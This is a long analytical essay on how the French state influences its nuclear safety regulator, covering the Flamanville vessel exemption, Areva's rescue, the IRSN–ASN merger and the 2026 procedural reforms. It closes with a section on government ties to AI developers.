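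Article 9 lets ASN authorise nuclear pressure equipment that does not meet every requirement. The applicant must show that it faces a "particular difficulty" and that the risks are sufficiently prevented or limited. It must also supply an analysis of the consequences, prepared with the operator, and usually a report from an approved inspection body on the remaining requirements. ASN consults an advisory commission on pressure equipment before deciding, and may attach conditions.

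ASN itself asked for the exemption. The ecology ministry's department for risk prevention drafted the order and the minister issued it, but the draft that the minister sent to ASN in February 2015 lacked the exemption. ASN's *Avis n°2015-AV-0231* (2015), dated 21 April, two weeks after the defect became public, proposed an article very close to the later Article 9. The commissioners wanted a permanent way to deal, case by case, with difficulties in proving compliance. Laponche calls the order "ad hoc" and believes the government invented the procedure to spare EDF and Areva. The timing is certainly suspicious, but he seems to be wrong about who wanted the exemption.

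In ASN's *Avis n°2015-AV-0249* (2015), dated 8 December, the commissioners approved a revised draft of the order and noted that it included their proposals. Six days later, Chevet told Areva to apply for an exemption, although the minister did not sign the order until 30 December.

Chevet could do this because the power originally came from a decree of 1 July 2015. The decree allowed exemptions for many kinds of hazardous equipment, and its Article 9 set out how ASN could use them for nuclear parts. The order restated this route and made it more precise. But the route was effectively new for the Flamanville vessel, which was older than both texts, and the decree itself came after the disclosure. In April 2015 ASN had also asked the minister to add a temporary exemption to the previous order, from 2005, which suggests that the older order contained nothing suitable.

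ASN had a reason for its request beyond Flamanville. France was already rewriting these rules after a 2014 European directive, and ASN thought the 2005 transitional arrangements had been inadequate. Still, ASN had known about the Flamanville results for several months, and the commissioners very likely had that vessel in mind. An exemption with conditions gave them a lawful way to approve the vessel, and they may have preferred that to a choice between scrapping it and ignoring the rules.

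The public consultation on the order drew only five contributions, according to the ministère du Développement durable's *Motifs de la décision*. ASN received 571 when it consulted on the vessel itself in 2018.

### A rescue that waited for a safety finding

By the end of 2016, the state planned to put up to €4.5 billion of new capital into Areva, with two Japanese companies adding €500 million. Under the plan, Areva would also sell its reactor business to EDF for about €2.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2017). EDF was reluctant to buy, and Nuclear Engineering International reported that EDF would invest only if ASN reached favourable conclusions on the Flamanville tests and quality audits at three Areva factories went well.

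A government that wants to put money into a failing company needs approval from the European Commission, since the aid may harm competitors. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1021* (2017), of 10 January, allowed the €4.5 billion on two conditions. One was that the Commission approve EDF's purchase of the reactor business under its merger rules. The other concerned the vessel, and France could satisfy it in either of two ways:

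- ASN could conclude, from the test results, that the excess carbon did not make the parts unfit for use.
- EDF could waive its own condition about the vessel and buy the business anyway.

Areva needed cash before either of these could happen, so the Commission also approved a €3.3 billion loan from the state, according to World Nuclear News' *European Commission approves Areva restructuring plan*. The vessel mattered even to officials with no responsibility for nuclear safety because, according to the same report, Areva was to pay a significant part of its restructuring costs by selling assets, above all the reactor business. If EDF refused to buy it, the plan would be short of money.

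The condition required only that ASN not find the parts unfit for use. It could therefore be met even though ASN had already found that the vessel did not comply with the rules.

| Who stood to lose | What a refusal by ASN put at risk | Could a waiver by EDF have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Areva | €4.5 billion of state capital and €2.5 billion from the sale | Yes |
| The state as lender | Repayment of the €3.3 billion loan | Probably |
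| EDF | A reactor with a construction budget of more than €10 billion | No |
| The state as owner | Most of EDF's loss, and most of the remaining value of Areva | Only the part that concerned Areva |
| EDF's project at Hinkley Point in England | A British credit guarantee that depended on Flamanville running by the end of 2020 | No |

The amounts overlap, so they cannot be added together. EDF might also have claimed compensation from Areva as the supplier, but that would mostly have moved the loss from one state-owned firm to another. The €2.5 billion purchase price was largely the same kind of transfer, because the state owned well over four-fifths of EDF. More than €2 billion of the price was therefore in effect the state's own money, and most of it went to a seller that the state also controlled. EDF missed the 2020 date in the British guarantee by years anyway.

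EDF could waive its condition, which weakens the claim that Areva's rescue depended on ASN. If ASN had rejected the vessel, the government, which controlled EDF, could still have pressed it to buy, and the purchase would have released the aid. This would have been awkward, because EDF's outside shareholders could have asked why it was paying for a manufacturer whose most prominent new vessel the regulator had just rejected. The Flamanville reactor itself, however, could not start without ASN's authorisation, and no minister or shareholder could override that requirement.

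ASN's commissioners understood the situation. In January 2017, the month of the Commission's decision, Chevet told a press conference that the manufacturers were in an "extremely difficult financial, economic and budgetary situation". His staff were still examining the file that Areva had sent in December.

### What ASN checked

ASN (2017) announced on 28 June that it considered both domes strong enough for every load they would face, including in an accident, but with less margin against fast fracture than originally intended.

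Areva and EDF carried out the analysis behind this conclusion, and it had three parts. The companies looked for cracks, measured the toughness of the steel, and worked out the worst stresses that the domes would have to bear. These stresses come mainly from thermal shock, when the temperature of the water in the vessel changes quickly. Then they combined the results in a single figure:

reserve factor = toughness ÷ (safety factor × stress)

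The reserve factor has to be above 1. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose sound steel has a toughness of 200, the worst thermal shock puts a stress of 80 on a crack, and the safety factor is 2. The reserve factor is then 200 ÷ 160, or 1.25. If the extra carbon lowers the toughness to 170, the reserve factor falls to about 1.06. The steel still passes, but its margin above 1 is only about a quarter of what it was. ASN said in its public notice that the carbon had significantly reduced the real factors but that they were above 1. The notice does not give the values.

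Inspectors detected no cracks in the domes, but the calculation assumed that each dome contained one of the smallest detectable size. To measure toughness, laboratories cut up other domes that Areva had made in the same way, including one meant for an American EPR that was never built. ASN hired outside bodies to supervise the work and made sure that laboratories independent of Areva did most of it. IRSN, then still a separate institute, made its own calculations, which gave no reason to doubt Areva's results.

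ASN also had Areva repeat some of the original factory tests, because it could no longer rely on Le Creusot's paperwork. The regulator had warned EDF about quality problems at the forge in December 2005, shortly before Areva bought it. A decade later, Areva's review of the forge's records found inconsistencies, alterations and omissions, some of them in test results. What Chevet called "concealed files" emerged in April 2016. In a practice dating back to the early 1960s, staff who found an anomaly dealt with it internally and put the papers aside instead of telling the customer or the regulator. By January 2017 ASN considered virtually all of the 100 such files on French nuclear installations acceptable for safety, except those on one reactor at Fessenheim. ARSCA (2018), an association of retired Areva staff, objected to the word "falsifications", arguing that nobody had concealed anything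 and that the records did not concern EPR parts. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Chevet's account. State ownership did not cause the practice, which began long before Areva owned the forge, but the practice also went undiscovered for ten years under a state-owned parent. A regulator evidently has to check a state-owned supplier's test results as thoroughly as any other supplier's.

After a public consultation, ASN confirmed its position in October 2017. EDF completed its purchase of the reactor business, renamed Framatome, which took over responsibility for the vessel on 1 January 2018. Framatome applied for the exemption that July. On 9 October, ASN authorised the vessel under Article 9 in *Décision n° 2018-DC-0643* (2018), in which ASN blamed the manufacturer for misjudging a known risk that available techniques could have avoided.

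The authorisation requires EDF to inspect the bottom of the vessel for cracks every ten years, at each full requalification of the main cooling circuit. EDF must also heat samples of similar steel in a laboratory for 17 years to simulate about 60 years of ageing in the reactor. ASN banned the use of the vessel head after 31 December 2024 because nobody had shown that similar inspections of it were feasible.

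### What became of the limit on the head

ASN based the date on how soon EDF could have a new vessel head. Making one would take about seven years, which in 2017 meant the end of 2024. At the time, EDF expected to start the reactor well before 2020, and ASN later calculated that the old head would have been in use for about four years.

By 2023 start-up had slipped to early 2024. The limit would have forced EDF to stop the reactor during its first fuel cycle to replace the head, and Framatome asked for more time. In ASN's *Décision n° 2023-DC-0760* (2023), the commissioners dropped the fixed date and let EDF keep the old head until the outage for the first full requalification, expected 15 to 18 months after start-up. They argued that this would avoid an extra shutdown and restart, both of which carry some risk, and that the head would still serve for less time than ASN had accepted in 2018.

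According to the same decision, if EDF had fitted the new head before start-up, the old one would not have become radioactive waste, and the workers replacing it would have avoided a collective radiation dose that ASN considered normal for such work. But start-up would have come about a year later. At the illustrative price used earlier, a year's output from a 1,600-megawatt reactor running at three-quarters of its capacity is worth about €630 million. The state would have borne practically the whole loss, because it completed its buyout of EDF three weeks after ASN's decision.

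ASN added that if the project suffered another long delay, EDF would have to reconsider replacing the head before starting the reactor. The reactor received its authorisation in May 2024 and started that September. ASN (2023) had expected the new head to be delivered by the end of summer 2024, but EDF announced its arrival only on 16 June 2026, according to *The shocking story of the Flamanville 3 lid* (Laponche and Labrousse, 2026).

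The new head arrived 25 months after ASN authorised the reactor to start, so waiting for it in 2024 would probably have taken far longer than the few months they estimate. Framatome might have worked faster, though, if the reactor had been standing idle without it.

ASNR's *Décision n° CODEP-DCN-2026-025339* (2026) authorised the replacement in April. EDF scheduled the requalification outage to begin on 26 September 2026, and Boursorama's *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie* (2026) lists the new head among thousands of planned operations. Poirier's *Après deux premières années chaotiques* (2026) reported that the work will take at least 350 days and cost several hundred million euros, though the head accounts for only part of that. On this schedule, the old head remained in service for about two years, almost 21 months beyond the original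 limit. EDF is not allowed to use it after the outage.

ASN therefore moved the deadline but kept the requirement to replace the head, and EDF has had to buy a new one. ASN based the first date on the manufacturing schedule and the second on the operating schedule. It could be flexible because it thought that no crack was likely to appear or grow quickly. That may well be correct, but the resulting deadlines never forced EDF to stop the reactor at an inconvenient time.

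### Whether ASN could have refused

On a favourable reading, ASN made a sound technical judgement and attached real conditions. The order of events supports this reading. ASN accepted Areva's method in principle, with reservations, in December 2015 and demanded further work in September 2016. Areva sent its results three months later. ASN had largely settled how it would judge the vessel before it knew whether the vessel would pass, and before EDF had agreed to buy Areva's reactor business. Outside laboratories and IRSN checked the results. ASN could also have finished much sooner if it had only wanted to help Areva.

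Laponche reads the same events as a fait accompli. EDF installed a vessel whose domes nobody had qualified, and the companies then argued that it was too late to correct them. Areva estimated that a new head would take at least 75 months. Both companies told ASN that correcting the bottom would have disproportionate consequences for cost, the timetable, the EPR design and the whole industry. ASN accepted that replacement was not reasonably feasible, which met the exemption's requirement of a "particular difficulty". Laponche objects that the difficulty was economic and of the companies' own making, and that a safety regulator should not be judging it. He also takes the limit on the head as an admission that the part is defective.

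ASN's *Synthèse des observations du public*, its reply to the 2018 consultation, explains that ASN treated the domes differently because EDF could inspect the bottom but not the head. This fairly answers Laponche's point about the head, since a part can be strong enough today and still need checks that nobody knows how to make. It does not address his complaint about the bottom, where the companies benefited from going ahead without the tests.

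Four anti-nuclear groups, including Greenpeace France, challenged the decision before the Conseil d'État, which rejected their case on 24 July 2019. The judges agreed that having no reasonable way to repair the vessel counted as a particular difficulty. They held that the exemption could cover essential reactor parts, including those made before the exemption existed, whether or not the manufacturer was at fault. They also found that ASN had ensured a level of safety identical to that of a compliant vessel. Since ASN itself had said that the margins were smaller, this can only mean that the vessel meets the required level. The groups had not challenged the conditions or offered specific evidence that the vessel was less safe, so the ruling settles whether the decision was legal but adds little to the engineering assessment.

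The ruling also confirms part of Laponche's argument. If a manufacturer's own fault does not count against its request for an exemption, the manufacturer can improve its chances by installing a doubtful part before the regulator has finished assessing it.

"Sunk cost" is a slightly inaccurate name for this problem. ASN had no reason to consider the billions that EDF had already spent, since a refusal would not have brought them back. But replacing the bottom of the vessel was a future cost, which a regulator may reasonably weigh against a small gain in safety. Replacing it before installation would have required a new forging and a wait, while replacing it afterwards meant taking apart a nearly finished reactor. EDF and Areva made a refusal more expensive by pressing on, and the state would have paid most of the cost.

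Both readings can be true, because the steel may be good enough even if ASN could not have refused it. To tell them apart, one would need to know what ASN would have done if the tests had gone badly. Its decisions on the two domes do not show this. EDF can inspect the bottom but cannot reasonably replace it, whereas it can replace the head but not inspect it. ASN would therefore have let EDF keep the bottom and limited the use of the head whether it cared only about inspection or only about what EDF could reasonably replace. A bottom that EDF could neither inspect nor replace would have shown which of the two mattered to ASN.

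The welds provide some indirect evidence. In 2019 ASN refused to accept them on calculations alone, although EDF had spent even more on the reactor by then. The money already spent evidently did not stop ASN from refusing, at least where a repair was possible, but by that time Areva's rescue no longer depended on ASN's decision.

If the lowest reserve factor was comfortably above 1, ASN hardly needed any pressure to approve the vessel, but if it was barely above 1, the choice of safety factor and test samples would matter a great deal. Records of what ministers, EDF and ASN's commissioners said to one another between December 2016 and June 2017 would show whether anyone seriously discussed a refusal and whether EDF had a waiver ready. Evidence of a waiver would count in ASN's favour, because the commissioners could then have refused without causing Areva to collapse.

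An early inspection of the bottom of the vessel will provide evidence on the engineering. EDF promised to do it within 30 months of first loading fuel. Loading took place in May 2024, so the inspection was due by November 2026, during the current outage. A new crack would undermine the reasoning behind the approval, and finding none would support it, though only for a reactor that has run for about two years.

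## How the state can change the regulator and its rules

No minister could lawfully tell ASN to withdraw its order on Tricastin or to accept the welds at Flamanville. But that protection comes from an ordinary act of Parliament, which a later act can change. A government that dislikes its regulator's decisions can change the regulator without interfering in its individual decisions, by redefining its task, reorganising its experts, cutting its budget, or rewriting the procedures by which firms apply for permits and opponents challenge them.

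Changes to the regulator or its rules are harder to judge than interference in a single case. A reform comes with official reasons, some of them good. It may shift many later decisions slightly, and nobody can point to one that would certainly have been different without it. The French state considered such a change in 2010, made one in 2024 and was preparing more in 2026, each time while it was also trying to sell or build reactors.

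### A former head of EDF asks the state to take back control

President Nicolas Sarkozy asked François Roussely, who had run EDF from 1998 to 2004, for a report on the future of the nuclear industry. Roussely finished it in June 2010, six months after the United Arab Emirates chose a Korean consortium over a French one to build its first nuclear plant. The public summary, *Avenir de la filière française du nucléaire civil* (Roussely, 2010), described an industry in trouble: construction was going badly in Finland and at Flamanville, and the availability of France's existing reactors had been falling for several years. The EPR was hard to build partly because of its safety features, including duplicated systems and a device to catch a melted core.

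He began his argument about ASN with trade, noting that aviation has worldwide safety standards while each country sets its own for nuclear power. He argued that politicians should decide how much nuclear risk a society should accept, and that safety requirements could not reasonably keep rising forever. He proposed a working group, under the state's authority, to reconcile safety requirements with economic constraints. He also wanted the state to reassert a sovereign role that it should not "abandon to an independent authority".

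Roussely seems to have thought of the regulator as part of the industry, since he listed ASN and IRSN among its important players. He also wanted to stop very minor events from making people suspicious of the whole technology, which was partly a complaint about how ASN communicated.

Roussely did not ask for unsafe reactors, and the experts he consulted unanimously rejected selling cheap models with weaker safety. His formal recommendation on ASN was only to re-examine and reaffirm its mission as the 2006 law defined it. He and ASN disagreed more about old reactors. He wanted the state to support running them for 60 years "at constant safety", whereas ASN used its ten-year reviews to bring them closer to current standards. The difference was worth a great deal of money to EDF, which had 58 reactors.

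André-Claude Lacoste, ASN's chairman, answered him before a committee of deputies on 2 February 2011, as the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 41* (2011) records. Lacoste had seen only the public summary and had attended no meeting about acting on it. He did not dispute that cost mattered, but pointed out that the rules already referred to economically acceptable conditions, and gave an example of how ASN applied them. Some years earlier, ASN had learned that filters in EDF's emergency cooling systems might clog after a leak. It let the plants stay open but made EDF bring in a third supplier, Mitsubishi, to speed up the work, which still took five to seven years.

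He also gave an example of strictness that proved justified. In the early 1990s, after a defect appeared, the French regulator made EDF gradually replace its reactors' vessel heads at great expense. He said the Americans preferred to treat the defect as a problem with French parts until the vessel head of an American reactor almost wore through in the early 2000s.

Lacoste was much less willing to accept government control. When a deputy asked whether a government commissioner sat at ASN, he replied that, to put it politely, he did not want one. He said nuclear regulators around the world were becoming more independent, and appointing a commissioner would go against that trend. He described ASN as a part of the state that did not report to the government. He also told the deputies that they should consider replacing ASN's leaders if the operators ever all praised it.

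Exports also caused friction. A deputy quoted an unnamed minister as complaining that ASN overstepped its role by objecting to the export of reactors less safe than the EPR. Lacoste said ASN could not ban any export, but if a foreign regulator asked about a reactor that fell short of French standards, ASN would say that nobody could build it in France. ASN needed no special power to give such an answer, which might well lose a state-owned champion a sale.

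Roussely was right that unelected commissioners should not decide alone how much risk a country accepts. But the state had always kept some control over that question, because ministers still adopted the general safety rules. His proposal would have changed something only if the state had used it to intervene in individual decisions or to freeze the standard for old reactors.

The state also planned at the time to cut IRSN's grant by €30 million, which a deputy put at 12%. A charge on the operators then restored the same amount. Lacoste welcomed the idea of making operators pay for oversight, provided the arrangement was transparent. The episode shows how easily an annual budget can disrupt a body whose experts need years to train, though nothing in the exchange suggests that the cut was a punishment for unwelcome advice.

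Five weeks after the hearing, a tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan. After that, any French government would have found it hard to argue that safety demands had become excessive. No law narrowed ASN's mission, and in 2015 Parliament agreed to strengthen its sanctions. Because the accident came so soon after the hearing, it is impossible to tell whether ASN won this dispute on its merits.

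### Merging the experts into the regulator

Lacoste had also asked politicians not to change the division between ASN and IRSN. He said the two bodies had some friction but worked well together, and that keeping the arrangement was better than starting a reform. In February 2023, a year after President Macron announced the six EPR2s, the government decided to merge most of IRSN into ASN.

Its main reason was speed. The regulator would soon have to examine the new reactors, life extensions for the old ones, and several small-reactor designs at the same time. The government argued that a single body could handle these reviews more smoothly, without formal exchanges between two institutions at each stage. It also expected a larger authority to pool research and attract engineers more easily. Bernard Doroszczuk, then ASN's chairman, supported the plan, while IRSN's staff went on strike against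 it.

The government tried to do this quickly by adding the merger as an amendment in the Assemblée nationale. The Senate had already passed the bill it amended, which was meant to speed up the construction of reactors near existing sites. An amendment doesn't need the impact study or the opinion from the Conseil d'État, which advises on draft laws, that a government bill normally requires. In March 2023 the deputies voted to keep the two bodies separate. A joint committee of both houses then settled the final text in the *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire* (Bregeon and Gremillet, 2023), and the law of June 2023 did not include the merger.

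Parliament's refusal lasted about a year. In July 2023 its scientific office, OPECST, recommended a single large authority, which made the government's position much easier to defend. The energy transition minister presented a separate bill in December. A reshuffle the following month moved energy policy into the economy ministry, which manages the state's shares in EDF. In March 2024 the Assemblée passed the bill by 260 votes to 259. It became law on 21 May, under a title linking it to reviving the nuclear industry.

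Opponents of the merger objected mainly to putting assessment and decision-making in one organization. Outsiders could compare IRSN's published advice with ASN's decisions, but in a merged body, colleagues can settle a disagreement in conversation before anyone writes it down. Even if nobody suppresses anything, an engineer who expects the decision-makers to reject a recommendation may not press it.

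The separate experts were not always stricter than ASN, as their 2016 disagreement over the steam generators showed. Keeping them separate was valuable because it made such disagreements visible, whichever body was more cautious.

The promised gain in speed is also uncertain. A merger can save the time two institutions spend exchanging formal letters, but engineers still have to wait for EDF's data and check its calculations. The merger also took up managers' time just as the workload was rising.

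Parliament required ASNR to assign assessment and decision-making to different people and to publish expert results. A future commissioner who ignored these safeguards would break the law. But much of the detail of these safeguards is in ASNR's internal rules, which the college can rewrite by majority vote, and the President's three appointees form a majority.

Little evidence has emerged about how the merged body performs. According to La Lettre's *L'ASNR cherche un appui technique sur le dossier des EPR2 de Gravelines* (2026), in October 2026 ASNR was looking for an independent firm to examine EDF's environmental impact study for two EPR2 reactors at Gravelines. ASNR may have wanted an outside opinion because it no longer gets one from IRSN, or it may have lacked the staff to do the work. Examining an environmental study is also different from assessing reactor safety, so the tender is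 weak evidence of the state of ASNR's core expertise.

A better test would compare ASNR with IRSN in its last years. If ASNR's experts produce fewer opinions than IRSN did, publish them later or almost never disagree with the final decision, the critics will have a strong case. Faster reviews with as much visible disagreement as before would support the government's position.

### Faster procedures in 2026

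The Nuclear Policy Council met on 12 March 2026 and called for rules that would let new nuclear projects go ahead as soon as possible. The first result was a package of two draft decrees and a draft ministerial order, on which the government consulted from 12 June to 12 July.

The main text is the ministère de l'économie's *Décret portant diverses dispositions d'accélération et de simplification des procédures*. It would make four changes from 1 January 2027:

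- People other than the operator would have six months, instead of two years, to challenge decisions on a nuclear installation.
- The Conseil d'État would hear challenges to a long list of related decisions, such as environmental authorisations and building permits, as both first and last court.
- In its environmental study, an operator would describe how it will meet the national rules on radioactive waste. At present it must justify that its installation is compatible with them.
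- A test based on calculated radiation doses would decide which installations count as low-risk under the nuclear liability rules. At present an installation with its own off-site emergency plan cannot qualify.

For many decisions, the current two-year limit on challenges is extended until two years after the installation starts up. The draft would also end this extension for a large group of decisions, including the technical requirements that go with an authorisation. Suppose ASNR publishes a requirement for the first EPR2 in January 2030 and the reactor starts in June 2038. A local group could challenge the requirement until June 2040 under the current rules, but only until July 2030 under the draft.

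This could matter because opponents often learn of a problem only during construction. The carbon in the Flamanville vessel became public in 2015, eight years after the government authorised the reactor.

Laponche, who had also criticised the approval of that vessel, attacked the draft in *Le décret scélérat* (2026), roughly "the villainous decree". He points out that the draft's official title refers to small and innovative reactors, although it applies to every civil nuclear installation, including EDF's existing plants, fuel factories and waste stores. He is right, and the ministry's own notice lists operators of nuclear installations in general as those concerned.

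He also objects to replacing "justify" with "describe" in the passage on waste. The new wording seems weaker, because an operator can describe its plans without proving that they will work. But the draft also requires a study of where the waste will go and whether existing storage facilities have room for it. For a new type of reactor, whose waste may have no established disposal route, such a study might be more informative than a general statement of compatibility. That depends largely on what the national waste plan requires the study to contain.

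Laponche's complaint about the courts is harder to dismiss. He expects groups that oppose a project to face a more complex and expensive procedure, have less time to prepare for it, and lose the chance to appeal. Few voluntary associations could find a weakness within six months in a file as long as EDF's start-up application for Flamanville.

The government can reasonably reply that operators themselves have only two months to challenge a decision. A quick final ruling can also help opponents, because a court is freer to rule against a project before EDF has poured the concrete than ten years later. A better compromise would be to keep the single court but let challengers return when important new evidence emerges.

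Laponche also warns of pressure on ASNR to review safety files more quickly. This decree would not shorten any of ASNR's reviews, so that warning must be based on the other texts in the package or on the general direction of policy. It is unclear whether the government has signed the decree since the consultation ended.

The second initiative is a bill that the minister delegate for energy, who serves under the economy minister, presented on 14 October, according to the Élysée's *Compte rendu du Conseil des ministres du 14 octobre 2026* (2026). It supplements the 2023 law on faster construction and would make the industry's large projects easier to carry out, especially new plants for treating and recycling used fuel. Orano, the state-owned fuel company, therefore has the most to gain. The government has published the Conseil d'État's non-binding opinion on the bill, *Avis sur un projet de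 loi portant diverses dispositions*.

Senators had already proposed their own bill. According to the Sénat, they argued that the 2023 law left out essential installations such as fuel plants and that the order of its procedures did not suit new types of reactor. The demand for faster procedures therefore does not come only from the ministry that looks after EDF's value.

| Text | Who put it forward | Does the same ministry manage the state's EDF shares? | Latest known step |
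|---|---|---|---|
| Draft decree on procedures | Economy ministry | Yes | Consultation ended on 12 July 2026 |
| Nuclear bill | Minister delegate for energy, under the economy minister | Yes | Presented to the Council of Ministers on 14 October 2026 |
| Senators' bill | Members of the Senate | No | Introduced in 2026 |
| Loan for the EPR2s, in the 2027 budget | Government | Yes | Parliament had not yet adopted the budget on 8 December 2026 |

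At its 14 October meeting, the Council of Ministers also dealt with a decree on faster procedures. The decree is probably not the text that Laponche criticised, because its title matches the 2023 law.

The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 25* shows that when the economy minister, Roland Lescure, appeared before deputies, they wanted to ask him about both the nuclear revival and the price of electricity. His ministry also holds the state's shares in EDF and drafted the rules on who may challenge a nuclear project and how long they have to do so. A minister with these duties could, even in good faith, underrate the value of a lawsuit that would delay the programme.

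### The six EPR2 reactors

Under the programme behind these texts, EDF is to build two EPR2 reactors each at Penly in Normandy, at Gravelines, and at Bugey, near Lyon. According to LCP's *Stratégique pour le pays*, the reactors will have a combined capacity of 9,900 megawatts and should start between 2038 and 2043. EDF puts the cost at about €100 billion, including inflation.

On 8 December 2026 Macron announced that the European Commission had cleared the way for the financing. Blick's *La France relance massivement son programme nucléaire* (2026) describes the clearance as a "comfort letter", an assurance that EDF needed before it could commit. A Commission source called it a political agreement and expected the formal decision in 2027. The state loan may not exceed €60 billion. EDF's board was due to take the final investment decision two days later, on 10 December.

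The state worked closely with EDF on the talks with Brussels. The Nuclear Policy Council had told all state services and EDF to do whatever was necessary to finish the talks in time for a decision in 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *French ministerial council reiterates need for nuclear revival*. La Lettre's *Les négos sous tension d'EDF avec Bruxelles sur le financement des EPR2* (2026) described them as presenting a common front in October. This is normal for an owner that wants its company to succeed, but it also means that few people in government have a reason to argue for a slower timetable.

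The state has also begun to commit itself through work at the reactor sites. The 2023 law lets EDF prepare a site before the government authorises the reactors. EDF has started earthworks at Penly, and a decree of 20 August 2026 authorised preparatory work at Gravelines, according to World Nuclear News' *Second EPR site authorised for site preparations* (2026). Two months later, ASNR was still looking for a firm to help it examine the environmental study for the Gravelines reactors. EDF plans to pour the first concrete at Penly in March 2029. If ASNR then finds a serious fault in the design, it will again have to raise the problem after the state has spent heavily on the site.

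Joël Barre, who coordinates the nuclear revival for the state, told deputies on 2 December that the design, cost estimate and industrial capacity had reached a good level of maturity. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, a leader of the left-wing opposition, complained that no complete plan of the reactors exists. Both may be right, because a design can be mature by the standards of a large project and still lack many detailed drawings. Flamanville is a reason to take the missing drawings seriously, since EDF began building there before finishing the detailed design.

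Macron also named sites for eight more reactors and asked EDF to consider three further sites by 2030, which could bring the total to 20. One of the named sites is Blayais, on the Gironde estuary, where the existing plant flooded in late 1999. Another possible site is Tricastin, where ASN closed four reactors in 2017 because of the weak embankment. Neither choice is necessarily wrong, since engineers can protect a plant against floods and earthquakes. But the President announced Blayais before ASNR had ruled on any new reactor there, so ASNR would have to contradict him to reject the site.

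Each year of delay to an EPR2 reactor could cost the French state about €650 million, before any extra interest or construction costs. A 1,650-megawatt EPR2 running at three-quarters of its capacity would produce about 10.8 TWh a year. At the highest guaranteed price, €100 per megawatt-hour, a year's delay would cost EDF about €1.1 billion in sales. The state owns EDF, so it would bear that loss, but if the market price were €60, it would also save about €430 million in payments under the guarantee.

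### Who should decide what safety costs

Elected governments have a strong claim to decide how much a country spends on nuclear safety. Money spent on a thicker wall can't be spent on hospitals, and ASNR's commissioners don't have to balance the two or answer to voters for the price of electricity. Delay harms the public as well as EDF. Barre told the deputies that the new reactors must eventually replace the existing fleet, and that annual electricity consumption could reach about 800 TWh by 2050, far above the present level. If the reactors are late, France may have to pay more for its power or burn more gas.

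This argument would justify a minister openly changing a general safety rule and explaining how much extra risk the public would bear for cheaper electricity. ASNR would publish its opinion, and voters could judge the trade-off. The 2024 law instead changed who can see the experts' disagreements with the regulator, and the 2026 draft decree would limit who can go to court. Both make it harder to notice any shift in the balance between safety and cost, without setting a monetary value on safety or specifying how much risk is acceptable.

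The reforms may also not address the main causes of delay. The courts did not cause the long delays at Flamanville or the shortage of welders that slowed EDF's repairs in 2022. Shorter time limits for lawsuits may still save months on a new site, where opponents can challenge many separate permits.

State ownership only partly explains such reforms. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to overhaul its rules and to decide on new reactors within 18 months, although private companies own most American reactors. A government that wants nuclear power badly enough will press its regulator even if it doesn't own the reactors. Ownership gives the government a financial stake as well as a political one, and in France the people who manage that financial stake work in the same ministry as the people who draft the procedures.

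### Brakes on the government

Parliament has been the most effective check so far. It stopped the merger in 2023, when the government tried to skip the usual preparation, and came within one vote of stopping it again. But the government could keep reintroducing the plan until it passed. Undoing the merger would now take another law, and many of IRSN's working habits would be hard to recreate. Parliament also has little say over decrees, which the government adopts without a vote.

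The courts can annul a decree. If the government adopts the decree on procedures, opponents can ask the Conseil d'État to annul it. The Conseil will already have advised on the text, but different members advise and judge, which reduces the conflict between the two roles. The courts have less power over an act of Parliament. The Conseil constitutionnel can reject a law that breaches the constitution, but no article of the constitution mentions a nuclear regulator or an independent expert institute.

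European law protects the existence of an independent regulator better than any particular design for one. Under the nuclear safety directives, a government that put ASNR back under the industry ministry would probably face a case before the EU's Court of Justice. But the directives do not require a separate institute for experts, so they did not protect IRSN. As Lacoste told the deputies in 2011, the directives set broad principles and leave the technical detail to national regulators, who coordinate it through an association called WENRA.

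WENRA makes it harder for France to lower its standards quietly. In Lacoste's time it brought together the heads of 17 regulators, who unanimously agreed on safety objectives for new reactors. These objectives are close to those of the EPR. They are not law, but if France approved an EPR2 that didn't meet them, its neighbours' regulators would know, and foreign customers might ask why.

The Commission has much more power over state funding. Its state aid inquiry delayed EDF's investment decision. During the talks, the Commission sought to protect competition by demanding more power lines to neighbouring countries and the sale of some of the new reactors' output to other companies. No European body had a similar right to delay the merger of IRSN and ASN until France had shown that the merger would not weaken safety.

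The safety directive also requires each state to invite foreign experts to review its regulatory system at least every ten years. These experts can compare the law with practice and raise questions that French officials no longer ask. But they cannot force a government to follow their advice, and a state could reorganise its regulator and lose many of its specialists between reviews.

ASNR can publish its own opinions sooner, as ASN did on the 2015 order for pressure equipment. The preamble to the 2026 draft decree mentions the public consultation and the Conseil d'État, but no opinion from ASNR. The ministry may have thought time limits for lawsuits were not a safety matter. ASNR could still say publicly whether it expects to lose useful information if local groups have less time to go to court.

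## Government-backed AI developers and who oversees them

The French state owns all of EDF, finances its new reactors and chooses its chief executive. No government has a comparable hold over any of the leading American AI developers. Yet in June 2026 the US government forced one of them, Anthropic, to withdraw its two most advanced models, and weeks later the press reported that another, OpenAI, had discussed giving the government a 5% stake. In AI, unlike at EDF, state control and state ownership can develop separately.

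### From customer to owner

A government can support or control an AI developer in several ways, and only some of them create an ownership conflict.

A purchase contract is the loosest tie between a government and an AI developer. OpenAI has a contract with the US Department of Defense to supply AI services on classified systems. A government customer has no share in the developer's profits, but it loses a useful product if the model is shut down. The customer can also put pressure on a supplier. In February 2026 the department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company tried to negotiate the terms of its own contract.

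Public investment puts some state money at risk. The United Kingdom launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI start-ups in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. An equity stake ties the state's gains and losses to a particular company. The US government took a stake of roughly 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, owns a small part of Mistral, the leading French AI developer.

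A government can control the release of a model without funding its developer, if it has the legal power or can make a credible threat. Government involvement is greatest in a state-run laboratory, where the government pays the costs and decides what to build. Abu Dhabi's government runs one, the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the city's government backs, also develops models.

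### American plans for a public stake

OpenAI first suggested a public stake to the Trump administration in 2025, according to Semafor. The idea attracted wide attention in June 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half the shares of the top AI companies through a one-time tax. President Trump was considering a much smaller share. On 5 June he told reporters that a stake would make the American public partners in the industry and "would be a beautiful thing" (Axios, *Trump*, 2026).

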